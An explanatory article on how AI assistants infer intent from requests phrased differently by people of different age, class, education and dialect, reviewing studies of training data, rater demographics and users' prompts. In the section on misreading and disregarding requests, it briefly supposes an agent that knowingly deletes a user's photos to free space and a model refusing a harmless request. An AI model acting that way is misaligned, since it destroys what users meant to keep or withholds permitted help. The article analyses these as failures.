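# How AI systems interpret instructions from people who phrase things differently

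## What an instruction leaves the model to work out

People give instructions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in ordinary language, not memorised commands. These assistants run on large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from a very large amount of text and write replies piece by piece. People phrase their instructions differently depending on their age, schooling, first language and dialect. (A dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or social group, with its own regular grammar and vocabulary.) The model has to work out what each person wants from their wording.

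Suppose three people have phones with no free storage. Each wants room for new videos and wants to keep every photo. A technician writes, "Offload unused apps, clear caches, leave photo library alone." A retired woman writes that she tried to film her grandson's school play on Tuesday but got a message about there being no room, and that she has all her late husband's pictures on there. A fifteen-year-old writes, "storage is cooked, sort it pls." Plenty of pensioners write like the technician, but these three people differ in phrasing (their words, grammar, order and tone) while sharing the same intent, which is what a person wants to happen whether or not the words say it.

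Each request goes through four steps. First, the person chooses words. Second, the model works out what they mean, which here involves connecting "cooked" with "full" and treating a story about a school play as a request for help. Third, the model fills in what the words leave open. The teenager never mentioned photos, so the request is underspecified, meaning that it omits information the task needs or allows several readings. Fourth, the model acts. In a chat window, it writes an answer, and a bad one may waste a minute of the user's time. An agent, which is a model that uses tools such as files, browsers or databases to carry out multi-step tasks, could delete the photos itself. The owner couldn't tell from the empty folder which step went wrong.

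### Why the words are not enough

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of how people mean more than their sentences do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes his basic idea as a distinction between what a sentence means in general and what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. Grice explained the speaker's meaning in terms of what the speaker intends. For example, "Could you close the door?" is literally a question about ability, but people usually respond by closing the door.

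*Logic and conversation* (Grice, 1975) introduced the term "implicature" for meanings that a speaker suggests without strictly saying them. In one of Grice's examples, one person mentions being low on petrol and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The second person doesn't say that the station is open, but the reply would be irrelevant if the station were shut, so the first person infers that it is open, or at least that the second person has good reason to think so. A speaker can cancel a conversational implicature without contradiction, here by adding "but I don't know whether it's open."

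The hearer can make these inferences by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Grice's Cooperative Principle is that speakers should contribute what the purpose of the exchange requires. His maxims are to give enough information and no more, try to say what is true, be relevant, and be clear. The retired woman relies on this when she mentions her husband's pictures but never writes "do not delete photos". The mention has no other obvious purpose, so the hearer can infer the instruction. But how much information is enough depends on what the hearer already knows, and someone who has rarely used a chatbot has little basis for judging what it knows.

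Even a short request can leave out much of what the person wants. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who needs the fastest way to Terminal B. The traveller might ask for the quickest route, complain about the distance and ask for shortcuts, or just ask how to get to the gate for flight 718, without mentioning the terminal or the hurry.

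Single words are no more dependable. In *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication*, Furnas, Landauer and colleagues (1987) studied the words people spontaneously chose for things in five areas where computers were coming into use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. In simulations, a system that recognised only its designer's favourite word failed 80 to 90 percent of the time in many common situations.

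The Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983) describes earlier experiments by the same researchers in more detail. They asked 48 secretarial and high school students to write instructions telling a typist how to correct a marked-up text. The probability that two students chose the same main verb for the same correction was 0.08. When one student met the same kind of correction twice, the probability of repeating the verb was only 0.34. Students also used one word for several intents, writing "change" when they wanted text replaced, transposed, inserted, moved or even deleted.

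Adding synonyms for each command only partly helps. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) reports from the 1987 work that even with 20 synonyms per command, the chance of a match reached only about 80 percent. When two people used the same term in an application with just 25 commands, they meant the same command only 15 percent of the time.

In another of the 1983 experiments, 337 university students described common objects so that a person or a computer could guess them. The descriptions averaged eight words and typically fitted other things besides the target, but readers still guessed right about 80 percent of the time. When students thought the reader was a computer, those with some computer training wrote shorter descriptions and those without it wrote longer ones. Readers did about equally well with descriptions from either group.

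People also repair mismatches in wording as they talk. Brennan found that pairs who keep discussing an object settle on a shared name for it, and often stick with that name even when a simpler one would do. In her experiments with simulated computer systems, users of the text version switched to the system's word 94 percent of the time when the system questioned theirs, and 37 percent of the time when it only used a different word in its answer. When a model acts on a single instruction without any back-and-forth, neither side has a chance to make these repairs.

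A current language model will not reject "erase" because its designer preferred "delete", since it was trained on both words in a great many contexts. This solves the 1987 problem in its literal form. The part about "change" remains, because recognising that word does not establish what the person wants. How well a model works that out depends on whose requests, and whose language, it learned from.

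### How a model learns to read requests

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. According to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), developers usually then train the model on example instructions with good answers, collect people's ratings of its responses, and adjust it towards the ones people rated highly. These later stages, called post-training, turn the text predictor into an assistant.

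The web is a lopsided sample of how people write. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that an active minority produces most web content and over-represents Western, educated and comparatively rich populations. Developers then filter the text for quality, which can narrow the sample further. One well-known pipeline, CCNet, uses a small language model trained on Wikipedia to score each page by perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the page's text, and removes pages that score above a threshold. Such a filter mostly keeps text in a neutral third-person register and in Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools teach and that dominates edited writing. The technician's writing might pass the filter, but the grandmother's story and the teenager's six words would presumably do worse.

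In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to estimate how much of 12 open pretraining collections is in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety that many Black Americans speak. The classifier labelled between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of documents as AAE in most collections, and 0.0009 percent in one that keeps only highly educational pages. They also tested 16 automatic filters, 13 of which were more likely to remove AAE texts than texts in the mainstream variety.

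The African American English (AAE) that remained in the training data was often a poor sample of the dialect. Three native speakers read samples from C4, a widely used collection of training text. Of the texts with recognisable AAE features, they judged 51 percent unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those did not look human-written, and some came from company social media accounts imitating AAE. About 12 percent of the AAE documents in C4 overlapped substantially with hip hop lyrics, which are a real part of Black culture but a poor guide to how someone makes an everyday request, such as asking for help with a tax form.

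The percentages are rough. The classifier learned from Twitter posts and may miss AAE in other kinds of writing. It also over-counts, since annotators found AAE features in fewer than half of the texts they checked, even where the classifier was most confident. Deas and colleagues also couldn't examine the unreleased training data for models such as GPT-4o. The finding about filters seems more likely to apply to those models, since commercial developers have the same reasons to filter.

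Pretraining text also has a training cutoff, the date after which the collection contains little or nothing. Words that caught on later therefore appear rarely in the model's training text, if at all.

The example instructions come from an even narrower group. Ziems and colleagues report that many began as templates for turning existing test questions into prompts. One large set, Natural Instructions, came from guidelines researchers wrote for paid crowdworkers. Such guidelines are supposed to be explicit and complete because the reader cannot ask questions, so a model that learns from them gets little practice finding a request in the middle of an anecdote. Stanford's Alpaca model learned from instructions generated by an older OpenAI model. OpenAI did use real requests for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following model, but they came mainly from people using its developer interface.

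### Who did the rating, and who does the asking

A model could learn from human ratings that the anecdote was a request. OpenAI described this as a goal for InstructGPT, which should "follow instructions, but also infer intention". Raters ranked several answers to the same prompt. Developers then used the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and adjusted the assistant to produce answers that score well.

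Many of these datasets assume a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the larger the gap, the nearer the probability gets to one or zero. In this basic form the formula has no term for who is judging. If younger and older raters disagree about which answer really met the request, the scores settle on a compromise that leans towards whichever group supplied more comparisons. (Some reward models also disfavour AAE.)

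The contributors whose demographics are documented are mostly young and well educated. Chalkidis reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found that OpenAI used 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Three quarters were under 35, 90 percent had a university degree, and 53 percent lived in Southeast Asia. OpenAI screened them partly for agreement with its own researchers' judgements. Anthropic's raters in 2022 all lived in the United States; 68 percent were White and about 80 percent were 45 or younger. OpenAssistant was a volunteer project with over 13,000 contributors. Their median age was 26, and Ziems and colleagues put the share of men at 89.1 percent.

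These figures are old for a field that changes so quickly. Some later projects deliberately recruited more widely, and developers now use other models for part of the judging. But Chalkidis found no comparable demographics in OpenAI's documentation from GPT-4 onwards, and little from the other companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether the raters behind current products are any different. It is also only a plausible guess that a 26-year-old misjudges answers to a 70-year-old's question. The demographics show who was missing from the rater pool, which is a reason to measure the effect.

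The people asking are a more mixed group. In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center (*How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, 2026).

| Age | Ever use chatbots | Use them daily | Extremely or very confident using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 66% | 31% | 31% |
| 30–49 | 61% | 34% | 23% |
| 50–64 | 42% | 19% | 12% |
| 65 and over | 23% | 7% | 6% |

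In 2024, 12 percent of people 65 and over had ever used a chatbot. Pew worded that question differently, so the near-doubling is approximate. The last column includes non-users. Among users alone, nearly half of those under 30 are highly confident, compared with roughly a quarter of those over 65. Pew did not ask how people phrase requests, but its results show that a product that works best for confident young writers would not suit many of the people now using it.

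### Misreading, disregarding and answering badly

A request can go wrong in three ways, which are easy to confuse but need different fixes.

The model may misunderstand the request, for example by taking "cooked" to mean overheated and advising the teenager to keep the phone out of the sun. It may understand but act against the user's intent, as when an agent recognizes that the retired woman wants her pictures kept but deletes them because that frees the most space. Refusing a harmless request that it read correctly is the same kind of failure. Or the model may understand and do roughly what the woman asked, but give her a worse answer than the technician got, such as a vague suggestion to remove some things instead of exact steps. Here, "understand" means only that the model has picked up the intent in a form that can guide its response.

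Kunievsky and Evans offer a stricter definition. A model comprehends intent if two prompts with the same intent produce the same probability distribution over answers, and two prompts with different intents produce different distributions. They admit that this is too strict for free text, where "three" and "3" are the same answer, so they also allow an evaluator to decide which differences count. They argue that models are likely to fall short because tone and word choice in human writing vary with the writer's mood, personality and habits, so a model can learn to change its answer when the style changes, even if the request stays the same.

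Their definition deliberately leaves out whether the answer is right. A model with economic data only up to 2020 might give the same outdated reply to every phrasing of a question about 2023, and it would still count as having understood the question. Consistency alone therefore proves little, because a model could misread every phrasing in the same way. And if the technician gets better steps than the grandmother, that counts as a failure of comprehension under the definition, even if the model understood both requests and answered one badly.

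To separate these cases, researchers can use a probe, a simple classifier that tests whether information such as "this user wants the photos kept" can be read from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe finds the information and the model deletes the photos anyway, misunderstanding is a less likely explanation, but still a possible one, because information can be present in the activations without affecting what the model does. To test for that effect, researchers can use activation steering, in which they add a chosen direction to the activations, without retraining the model, and see whether its behaviour changes. To check for a worse answer, they can send the same request in two phrasings, confirm that both replies address the right problem, and have someone grade the replies without seeing who asked.

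## How class, education and experience shape the way people write to AI

The technician, the retired woman and the teenager are invented examples. To learn whether people from different backgrounds phrase their requests differently, researchers need prompts (the messages people type to a chatbot) and information about who typed them. The large public collections of chats include the prompts but not the writers' social class.

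### Social status

For *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 native English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant chose a place on a ten-rung ladder running from the worst off in society to the best off. The researchers called rungs 1 to 3 lower status, 4 to 7 middle and 8 to 10 upper. Most early participants chose the middle, so the researchers recruited another 380 people from the two ends. Participants also supplied up to ten of their most recent requests to a chatbot, for a total of 6,482 prompts.

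| | Lower | Middle | Upper | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in words | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 | Yes, lower against upper |
| Mean concreteness (1 to 5) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 | Yes, upper against the others |
| Prompts with a greeting, thanks or "please" | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% | No |
| Prompts with technical jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% | No |

A gap between groups is statistically significant if one that size would rarely appear by chance when the groups are really the same, but it can still be small.

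The largest gap is in length. On average, lower-status participants wrote prompts nearly 50% longer than upper-status participants did. Bassignana and colleagues suggest that people of higher status have wider vocabularies and so need fewer words, but they found no significant difference between the groups in the variety of words used. The topics may also explain the gap, since a question about getting out of debt needs more background than a question about wine. A few very long prompts may also have raised the average, for instance when someone pastes in an email for the chatbot to rewrite.

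To measure concreteness, the researchers used a list of 40,000 English words that people had rated from 1 (abstract, like words for ideas) to 5 (concrete, like words for things one can see or touch). The lower and upper groups differ by 0.09 points, about 2 percent of the scale's range, which is too small for anyone to notice when reading two prompts side by side.

The paper's abstract also links lower status with treating the chatbot as a person, by writing "hello" and "thank you". About 6 percent of lower-status prompts contained at least one of the five words on the researchers' list (hi, hello, please, thank and thanks), compared with about 4 percent of higher-status prompts, but the difference is not statistically significant. The jargon count is even rougher, because the list of technical words includes "store", so a simple word search would count a question about a shop.

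The researchers also trained a simple classifier to guess a writer's status group from the words in a prompt, ignoring their order. Its macro-F1 score was 39.25, where 100 would be perfect. For each group, the F1 score is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

For the upper group, P is the share of the classifier's "upper" labels that are correct, and R is the share of upper-status prompts that it labels "upper". Macro-F1 is the average of the three groups' F1 scores, so a small group counts as much as a large one.

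The baseline of 25.02 is low because it comes from always guessing the most common group, which scores zero for the other two. A program that guessed at random, naming each group as often as it occurs, would score about 33, so the classifier is only about six points better than chance. This gives little support to Bassignana and colleagues' suspicion that the groups' prompts would be easy to tell apart. Prompts carry some trace of the writer's status, but a system could not reliably infer someone's class from one prompt this way.

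The sample also has weaknesses, since people who do paid online tasks are probably more at ease with technology than the general public, and some may have invented their prompts or had a chatbot write them. People tend to judge their status against friends and neighbours, so two people with the same income may choose different rungs.

### Different wording or different requests?

Even the classifier's small advantage may have little to do with style, because the classifier also learned from words about the subject. The words most associated with upper-status prompts included "employee", "team" and "manager", while those most associated with lower-status prompts included "chicken", "to cook" and "cheap". Most of these words reflect what people were asking about, though none of the associations was significant.

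The groups differed more clearly in how they used chatbots. Upper-status participants used them more often, and more for writing, coding and data analysis. Lower-status participants more often wanted general knowledge, ideas or a chat. All three groups asked about money, but one lower-status participant asked "What is the best way to reduce my debt" while an upper-status participant asked "how long should I invest for?" Because these two people want different things, we can learn almost nothing from the length of their questions about how they would phrase the same request.

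A follow-up, *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026), has the same difficulty in a stronger form, because the writers in its data never reported their own status. Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues collected Reddit posts and YouTube captions from communities they took to be of lower or upper status. They found the lower-status communities through topics such as poverty and frugality, and the upper-status ones through hobbies such as golf and sailing.

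The lower-status Reddit posts contained more verbs, pronouns and adverbs, which usually mark informal writing. They were also about 18 percent longer on average, which fits the longer prompts in the survey. But explaining a debt takes more words than recommending a golf course, so the two studies may agree because the groups wrote about different subjects. The posts differed by about a seventh of a US school grade on a standard readability formula (7.04 against 7.18).

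### Education and prompting techniques

AI companies publish advice on how to write prompts, and people who follow it might get better answers. *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences* (Xue, Oh and colleagues, 2025) examined who uses such techniques without being told to. The researchers assigned the topics, which avoids much of the problem with subject matter.

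In November 2024, researchers recruited a nationally representative sample of 937 US adults. Each person got one of six topics at random, such as climate change, artificial sweeteners or highway repairs. Participants had to imagine that their neighbours were discussing the topic, and to question ChatGPT about it for at least five turns so that they could join in. Nearly all used GPT-4o.

From OpenAI's prompting guide, the researchers drew up a list of eight strategies:

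- giving context about how the answer will be used
- giving an example
- marking off parts of the prompt with symbols such as quotation marks
- setting a length
- setting a style or format
- asking the model to play a role
- asking for sources
- asking for step-by-step reasoning

ChatGPT labelled all 4,154 prompts, and three people checked about a fifth of them and mostly agreed with its labels.

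Xue and colleagues report that 19.1 percent of users (179 of 937) used at least one prompting strategy. But 190 of the 937 had submitted broken links or irrelevant chats, so the researchers analysed only 747 conversations, which raises the share to 24 percent. Either way, most people asked plain questions, and only 6.2 percent of all prompts contained a strategy. The most common strategy was giving context, which 10 percent of users did, though that figure may be too high because the instructions had supplied a context to repeat. Five people asked ChatGPT to play a role.

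With age, income, topic and other factors held constant, people used about 17 percent more strategies for each step up the education scale. This result is not very robust, because it is significant for the total count but not for any of the three categories of strategy. Each step on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican was associated with about 11 percent fewer strategies. People who already knew more about their topic also used fewer, perhaps because they had less to find out.

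It is less clear whether the strategies helped. The number of strategies a person used did not predict any of the features that Xue and colleagues measured in ChatGPT's answers, such as the number of links or headings. But people who asked for a style got simpler language, and people who asked for sources, a role or step-by-step reasoning got more complex language. Participants rated complex answers as lower in quality, although they also came away with more favourable attitudes on issues such as vaccination. Xue and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were correct, or whether people who asked plain questions got less of what they wanted.

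The count is also a poor measure of skill. The retired woman's story about the school play might well count as giving context, since it explains what she needs the storage for, but the technician's precise commands would probably not count as any strategy.

### Do people learn to write better prompts?

If experience teaches people to phrase requests well, differences between groups might shrink as everyone gets more practice. The most prominent evidence for such learning is *Learning curves*, the March Economic Index report from Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude. Anthropic analysed a large sample of Claude conversations from one week in February 2026 and compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else.

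The long-term users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The report's introduction gives this as a "10% higher success rate", a relative figure. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary that reproduces the report's table, lists the rates as 66.7 and 73.1 percent, a slightly wider gap than in Anthropic's statistical model. Long-term users also wrote more sophisticated prompts. For each extra year since a person signed up, understanding their prompts required almost one more year of schooling.

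According to the January edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026), Claude produces both measures. It judges from each conversation whether it completed the task, and it also estimates the schooling level. Anthropic compared these judgements with a human researcher's on a small set of chats and calls them directionally accurate, not exact. The success rate does not take into account the user's own opinion of the result.

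The schooling figure depends heavily on the task. In the January data, prompts about software needed 13.8 years of schooling and prompts about everyday life about nine. Anthropic (2026) found an even wider spread in its June edition, from over 16 years for prompts that led to academic papers to under 10 for recipes. Long-term users do more AI research and manuscript revision, while newer users ask for more haikus, sports scores and party food. If one conversation in five moved from everyday life to software, the average would rise by about nine-tenths of a year without anyone changing how they phrase their requests. The actual shift away from personal use was smaller, so it would explain only part of the rise. But the March report's chart of schooling levels is not adjusted for task, so it cannot show that people's phrasing became more sophisticated.

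When Anthropic compared the success rates of long-term and newer users within the same narrow task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap fell from 5 points to 3. After further adjustments for the model, country and type of use, it was 4 points. So the choice of task explains some of the gap but not all.

The remainder could still reflect who the users are. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start. People who got poor results may have left, and the data include only those who stayed. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. Sign-up date is also a rough measure of experience, since a newcomer to Claude may have used ChatGPT for years.

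Following the same people over time can separate learning from selection. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, did this with 11,905 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. They left out anyone who had used it in the previous three months, so that most of the remaining users would be new. They then divided each person's active days into quarters and compared the first quarter with the last.

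Individual Copilot users changed very little over the six months. Their sentences became 6 to 10 percent longer, and their task completion rate rose by 0 to 2 percent. Differences between frequent and occasional users were about ten times as large. People who went on to use Copilot heavily were already completing more tasks and writing longer sentences in their early conversations. Copilot's users as a group did change, but mainly because the people who joined later behaved differently.

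This makes selection the more likely explanation for most of Anthropic's gap, but doesn't settle the question. Hicke and Tomlinson studied an older product, and they also used a model to judge completion. Two human annotators agreed with each other on only 62 percent of the conversations they checked. Many chats that the model marked incomplete had no clear task, such as those where the user just typed "Hi". Some people may also have changed in opposite directions, which the averages wouldn't show.

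Long-term Claude users are more likely than newer ones to go back and forth with Claude and less likely to hand over a task in one message. If experience has taught them something, it may be this habit rather than better phrasing. Someone who corrects the first answer can recover from a misreading, however they worded the request.

### How wording settles into habit

*Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) examines wording separately from task. It uses chats from 7,955 users in WildChat, a public collection from a website that offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between 2023 and 2024. An earlier project had split each opening message into what the person wanted and the wording around it. In "Please write a Python program", for example, the wording is "Please" followed by a request.

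The researchers converted each piece of text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and form, and counted a new type whenever a piece was far enough from all the person's earlier ones. Among regular users, the average number of types after *i* conversations closely followed two formulas:

tasks ≈ 0.645*i* + 0.898

wordings ≈ 1.004 log(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

After 20 conversations, people had brought the chatbot about 14 types of task but used only three or four types of wording, most of which they had settled on within about five conversations.

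Different users' wordings stayed about as far apart as they gained experience, so there was no sign of a common expert style. Small early choices also persisted. Users who wrote "please" in their first five conversations used it in 29 percent of later ones, compared with 2.5 percent for everyone else. Some of that difference is surely because some people are generally more polite than others. Zhu and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for such tendencies and still found a strong link, but they acknowledge that chat logs cannot establish cause.

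The researchers identified people in WildChat by internet address, which can count two people as one or one person as two. The sample is also unusual, since Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users resemble Copilot's heaviest users more than its typical ones. Still, two quite different sets of chats suggest that habits form early and last. These habits may weaken when the technology changes, since Zhu and colleagues saw people experiment with their wording again after switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

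The way the public writes can change a lot even when individual habits persist. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from conversations users had chosen to share. The later prompts were less polite, more fragmentary and more indirect. The biggest change, 14.9 percentage points, was that users more often implied the action they wanted instead of spelling it out. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can work out for itself. That may be right, but the study did not follow individuals, and the Copilot results suggest another possibility, that newer users wrote this way from the start.

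### Whether different phrasing leads to different understanding

People who phrase their requests differently may still be understood equally well. Bassignana and colleagues collected prompts in their 2025 survey but not the answers, so we can't tell whether a 27-word prompt worked better than an 18-word one, worse, or the same. Extra words can obscure a request, but they can also supply details that a short request leaves out. The retired woman's longer message, for example, is the only one of the three that explains why the photos matter. In the 1983 experiment, readers did about equally well with descriptions of objects by students who wrote less and by those who wrote more.

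Comparing success rates between groups would not show whether Claude understands one group better than another, because the groups ask for different things. In Anthropic's January data, Claude judged 78 percent of everyday-life requests successful and 61 percent of software requests, probably because the software requests were harder.

The 2026 follow-up tested models but doesn't fill the gap either. The researchers gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of each post or caption and asked them to complete the text. The models adjusted only slightly to the writer's style. When the instructions named the writer's social status, the models often exaggerated the differences, for example by using even shorter words for lower-status writers than those writers used themselves. These are failures of imitation, and a model could imitate someone's style poorly but still understand exactly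 what that person was asking for.

In their survey paper, Bassignana and colleagues say that no benchmark yet measures how social status affects the performance of language systems. They cite earlier work in which performance varied with the social class of speakers in films and television shows, so the concern is reasonable. They also point out that existing tests suit some users' tasks better than others. A maths problem, which upper-status participants were more likely to ask about, is fairly easy to mark, but a brainstorming session or a general conversation is much harder because the answer's quality depends on what the person wanted.

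A direct test would be a perturbation study, which changes a text's wording while trying to keep its content fixed. Researchers could rewrite real requests from lower-status participants in the style of upper-status participants, then compare the answers to both versions using the blind grading described earlier. Claude tends to match the reading level of the prompt, so graders might find a simpler answer either easier to follow or less complete. Rewriting is harder when the original lacks a key term, as it often does when older adults describe a technical problem, because supplying the term adds information as well as changing the style.

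## How older adults describe problems without the technical terms

When an iPhone's screen doesn't rotate after someone turns the phone sideways, the Portrait Orientation Lock setting is a likely cause. Someone who knows that name can ask about it in a few words, but anyone else has to describe what happened, and may include irrelevant details and leave out an important one. There is less evidence than one might expect that older adults lack the right term more often than younger people do, though researchers often suggest it.

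### Why the right word may not come

Sharifi, Shomee and colleagues (2026) set out the usual explanation in *Helping the Helper*. Older people typically keep their general vocabulary, and often know more words than younger people, but their processing speed and working memory (the ability to keep several things in mind at once) tend to decline. Someone explaining a fault has to remember what happened while searching for words to describe it. Older adults also have more tip-of-the-tongue moments, when they know a word but can't retrieve it, and find it harder to produce verbs quickly. Verbs matter in a request because they usually name the action the person wants.

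Technical words are a weak spot in older adults' otherwise strong vocabulary. Many learned them late in life, without the practice younger people got at school and work, and software updates keep changing what they need to learn. Under strain, a person may replace the missing word with "it" or "the thing", borrow an everyday word, or recount everything that happened. People in the study by Sharifi and colleagues wrote "tongue" for voice commands and "power going off" for a locked phone.

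Many older adults know the technical terms and fix other people's phones, and a researcher of any age can lack the right term when searching outside her own field. Sharifi and colleagues did not test their participants' memory or word retrieval, so the explanation, which comes from earlier psychology, may or may not account for the messages they collected.

### What 57 requests for help looked like

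For the diary study, 27 people aged 60 to 87 agreed to spend up to eight weeks sending in questions about their phones and tablets as problems came up. The researchers collected 57 typed messages about 34 different apps. The messages ranged from 5 to 223 words, with a median of 65, and nine included a screenshot. Participants could also have sent voice messages or videos, but nobody did.

The researchers looked for features that made the messages hard to act on, and found four.

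| Feature | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness (missing context, such as the device or app) | 24 | A woman of 61 came back to her phone to find it "blown up so huge I can't move it" |
| Under-specification (a missing detail of the request) | 13 | A woman of 62, watching a cooking video, wrote that "I can't understand what they're saying" |
| Over-specification (details that don't bear on the fault) | 12 | A woman of 60 who couldn't download a phone statement explained that her son was away and his company needed it |
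| Verbosity (so many words that the problem is hard to find) | 9 | A man of 70 began with advice his wife had received from a "trusted source" and went on to say "I'm also confused" |

The cooking video might need captions, a translation or just more volume. The first two categories are similar because both kinds of message leave out something the helper needs, so both are underspecified in the broader sense of the word. Missing information was therefore a more common problem than rambling.

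The researchers also sorted the messages by what the person was asking. The largest group, 23 of the 57, came from people who didn't know which feature to try next. This fits the idea of a vocabulary gap, because someone who doesn't know that a feature exists can't ask for it by name.

The counts in the table are less reliable than they look. They add up to 58 because a message could have more than one feature, and the researchers did not report how many messages had none. One researcher did the first round of sorting and then discussed the results with colleagues. That researcher was guided by research on ageing and language, and so was likely to notice the problems it predicts.

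### From a story to a search query

Sharifi and colleagues then built a pipeline in which a language model clarifies the problem, paraphrases it and proposes a solution, always in that order. They tried it with GPT-4o and OS-Atlas, a much smaller open model designed to operate apps and websites. They ran GPT-4o between December 2024 and March 2025, so it is well behind today's assistants.

The prompts include three worked examples for the model. One starts from a real message by a 66-year-old woman who wanted to watch her "wolf utubes" with her phone or iPad held sideways. The picture no longer rotated when she turned the phone, and she didn't know why.

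First, the model looks for missing information and asks up to three questions. In the example, it asks what type of phone she has and whether the same thing happens in apps other than YouTube. She has an iPhone and doesn't know about the other apps. The model then combines her message and answers into a question that would work in a search engine: "How to turn off Portrait Orientation Lock on an iPhone?" Finally, it gives her short instructions to swipe down from the top-right corner of the screen, tap the button with a lock on it to turn the lock off, and turn the phone sideways again.

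The researchers told GPT-4o to reply "I don't know" if it was less than 90 percent confident that it had understood the problem or that its solution would work. They acknowledge that a model's stated confidence is only a rough guide.

The paraphrase helpfully leaves out the wolves, but it also drops the iPad, which may matter. It also adds a diagnosis, since the woman never mentioned a lock. The guess is reasonable, but if the fault lay in the YouTube app, she would end up looking in the wrong place. She might not notice, because the question is worded confidently, concerns a setting she has never heard of, and doesn't show that the model guessed.

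### How well the rewriting worked

The researchers tested the pipeline on 48 of the diary messages, leaving out the three used as examples and six that they couldn't understand without a screenshot or hadn't resolved. They used the original conversations between the older adults and their helpers to answer the models' questions. If a conversation didn't contain the answer, they replied "I do not know".

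Two of the researchers rated 33 of GPT-4o's paraphrases correct, 12 partly correct and 3 incorrect. The partly correct ones left out something essential or included an invented detail. One incorrect paraphrase was of a MacBook user's complaint that "the screen I'm working on" sometimes slid off to the right, leaving only the desktop. The user meant a window, but GPT-4o kept the word "screen" and dropped the make of computer, so the paraphrase was no easier to answer than the original.

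The researchers then checked whether each version of the query led to a correct solution.

| Who reworded the query | Source of the solution | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Google | 35.4% | 2.1% | 62.5% |
| OS-Atlas | Google | 35.4% | 10.4% | 54.2% |
| OS-Atlas | OS-Atlas | 10.4% | 10.4% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o | Google | 68.8% | 22.9% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 68.8% | 14.6% | 16.7% |

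The main result, 69 percent against 35, compares GPT-4o's rewording with a Google search on the original message. The researchers excluded Google's AI-generated answers. They never asked GPT-4o to solve the problem from the original message, so the test doesn't show that a chatbot needs the rewording. The reworded queries also contained new information from the follow-up answers, and the test can't separate the effect of that information from that of clearer wording.

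*Exploring Information Access in Aging Populations and Those With Dementia* (2026) reports a survey of 286 people in the United Kingdom with an average age of 73. About a third had dementia or mild cognitive impairment or were represented by a carer. Nearly all of the people surveyed used web search, but only 14 percent used chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some had difficulty phrasing their searches.

GPT-4o could also interpret a problem correctly and still answer it badly. Better phrasing would not have helped when it worked out that someone wanted to cancel a scheduled Lyft ride but directed them to a "Ride History" menu instead of "Trips" at the bottom of the screen.

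Next, 48 adults aged 19 to 47 each read five pairs of original and reworded messages. They said they understood 93.7 percent of the reworded messages and 65.8 percent of the originals. This comparison favours the rewording in two ways. The researchers used only the 33 paraphrases they had already rated correct, and they always showed the original first, so readers had already seen one description of the problem when they reached the reworded version. The researchers also didn't check whether readers had identified the right problem. People with experience helping older adults with technology did not understand significantly more of the originals than people without it, perhaps because experience can't supply a missing device name.

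Finally, 34 people aged 63 to 91 rated the model's follow-up questions and solutions. They said they could answer the questions 80 percent of the time, and "maybe" another 10 percent. They said they could follow the solutions' steps 81.6 percent of the time. The paper's abstract reports 94.7 percent, which includes the "maybe" answers. Again, the researchers showed only solutions they had rated correct, and participants judged the steps without trying them. People who were less proficient with mobile devices felt less able to follow the steps. Most participants rated their own proficiency highly, so the results may be too optimistic for those who need the most help.

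### Is it age?

Sharifi and colleagues collected no messages from younger people, so they can't show that younger people write differently. A 25-year-old who texts a friend that "the bank app is broken" also leaves out the type of phone. Unfamiliarity can apparently make young people wordy too, as it did with the students in the 1983 experiments who had no computer training.

At first, the researchers received only about one message per person per week. In follow-up interviews, many participants said they asked family or friends first and contacted the researchers only if the problem remained. The researchers then recruited helpers, who passed on their exchanges with the older adults they assisted. Of the 27 participants, 17 joined this way. The sample therefore leans towards people who rely on others, and some of the messages describe problems that someone had already failed to fix.

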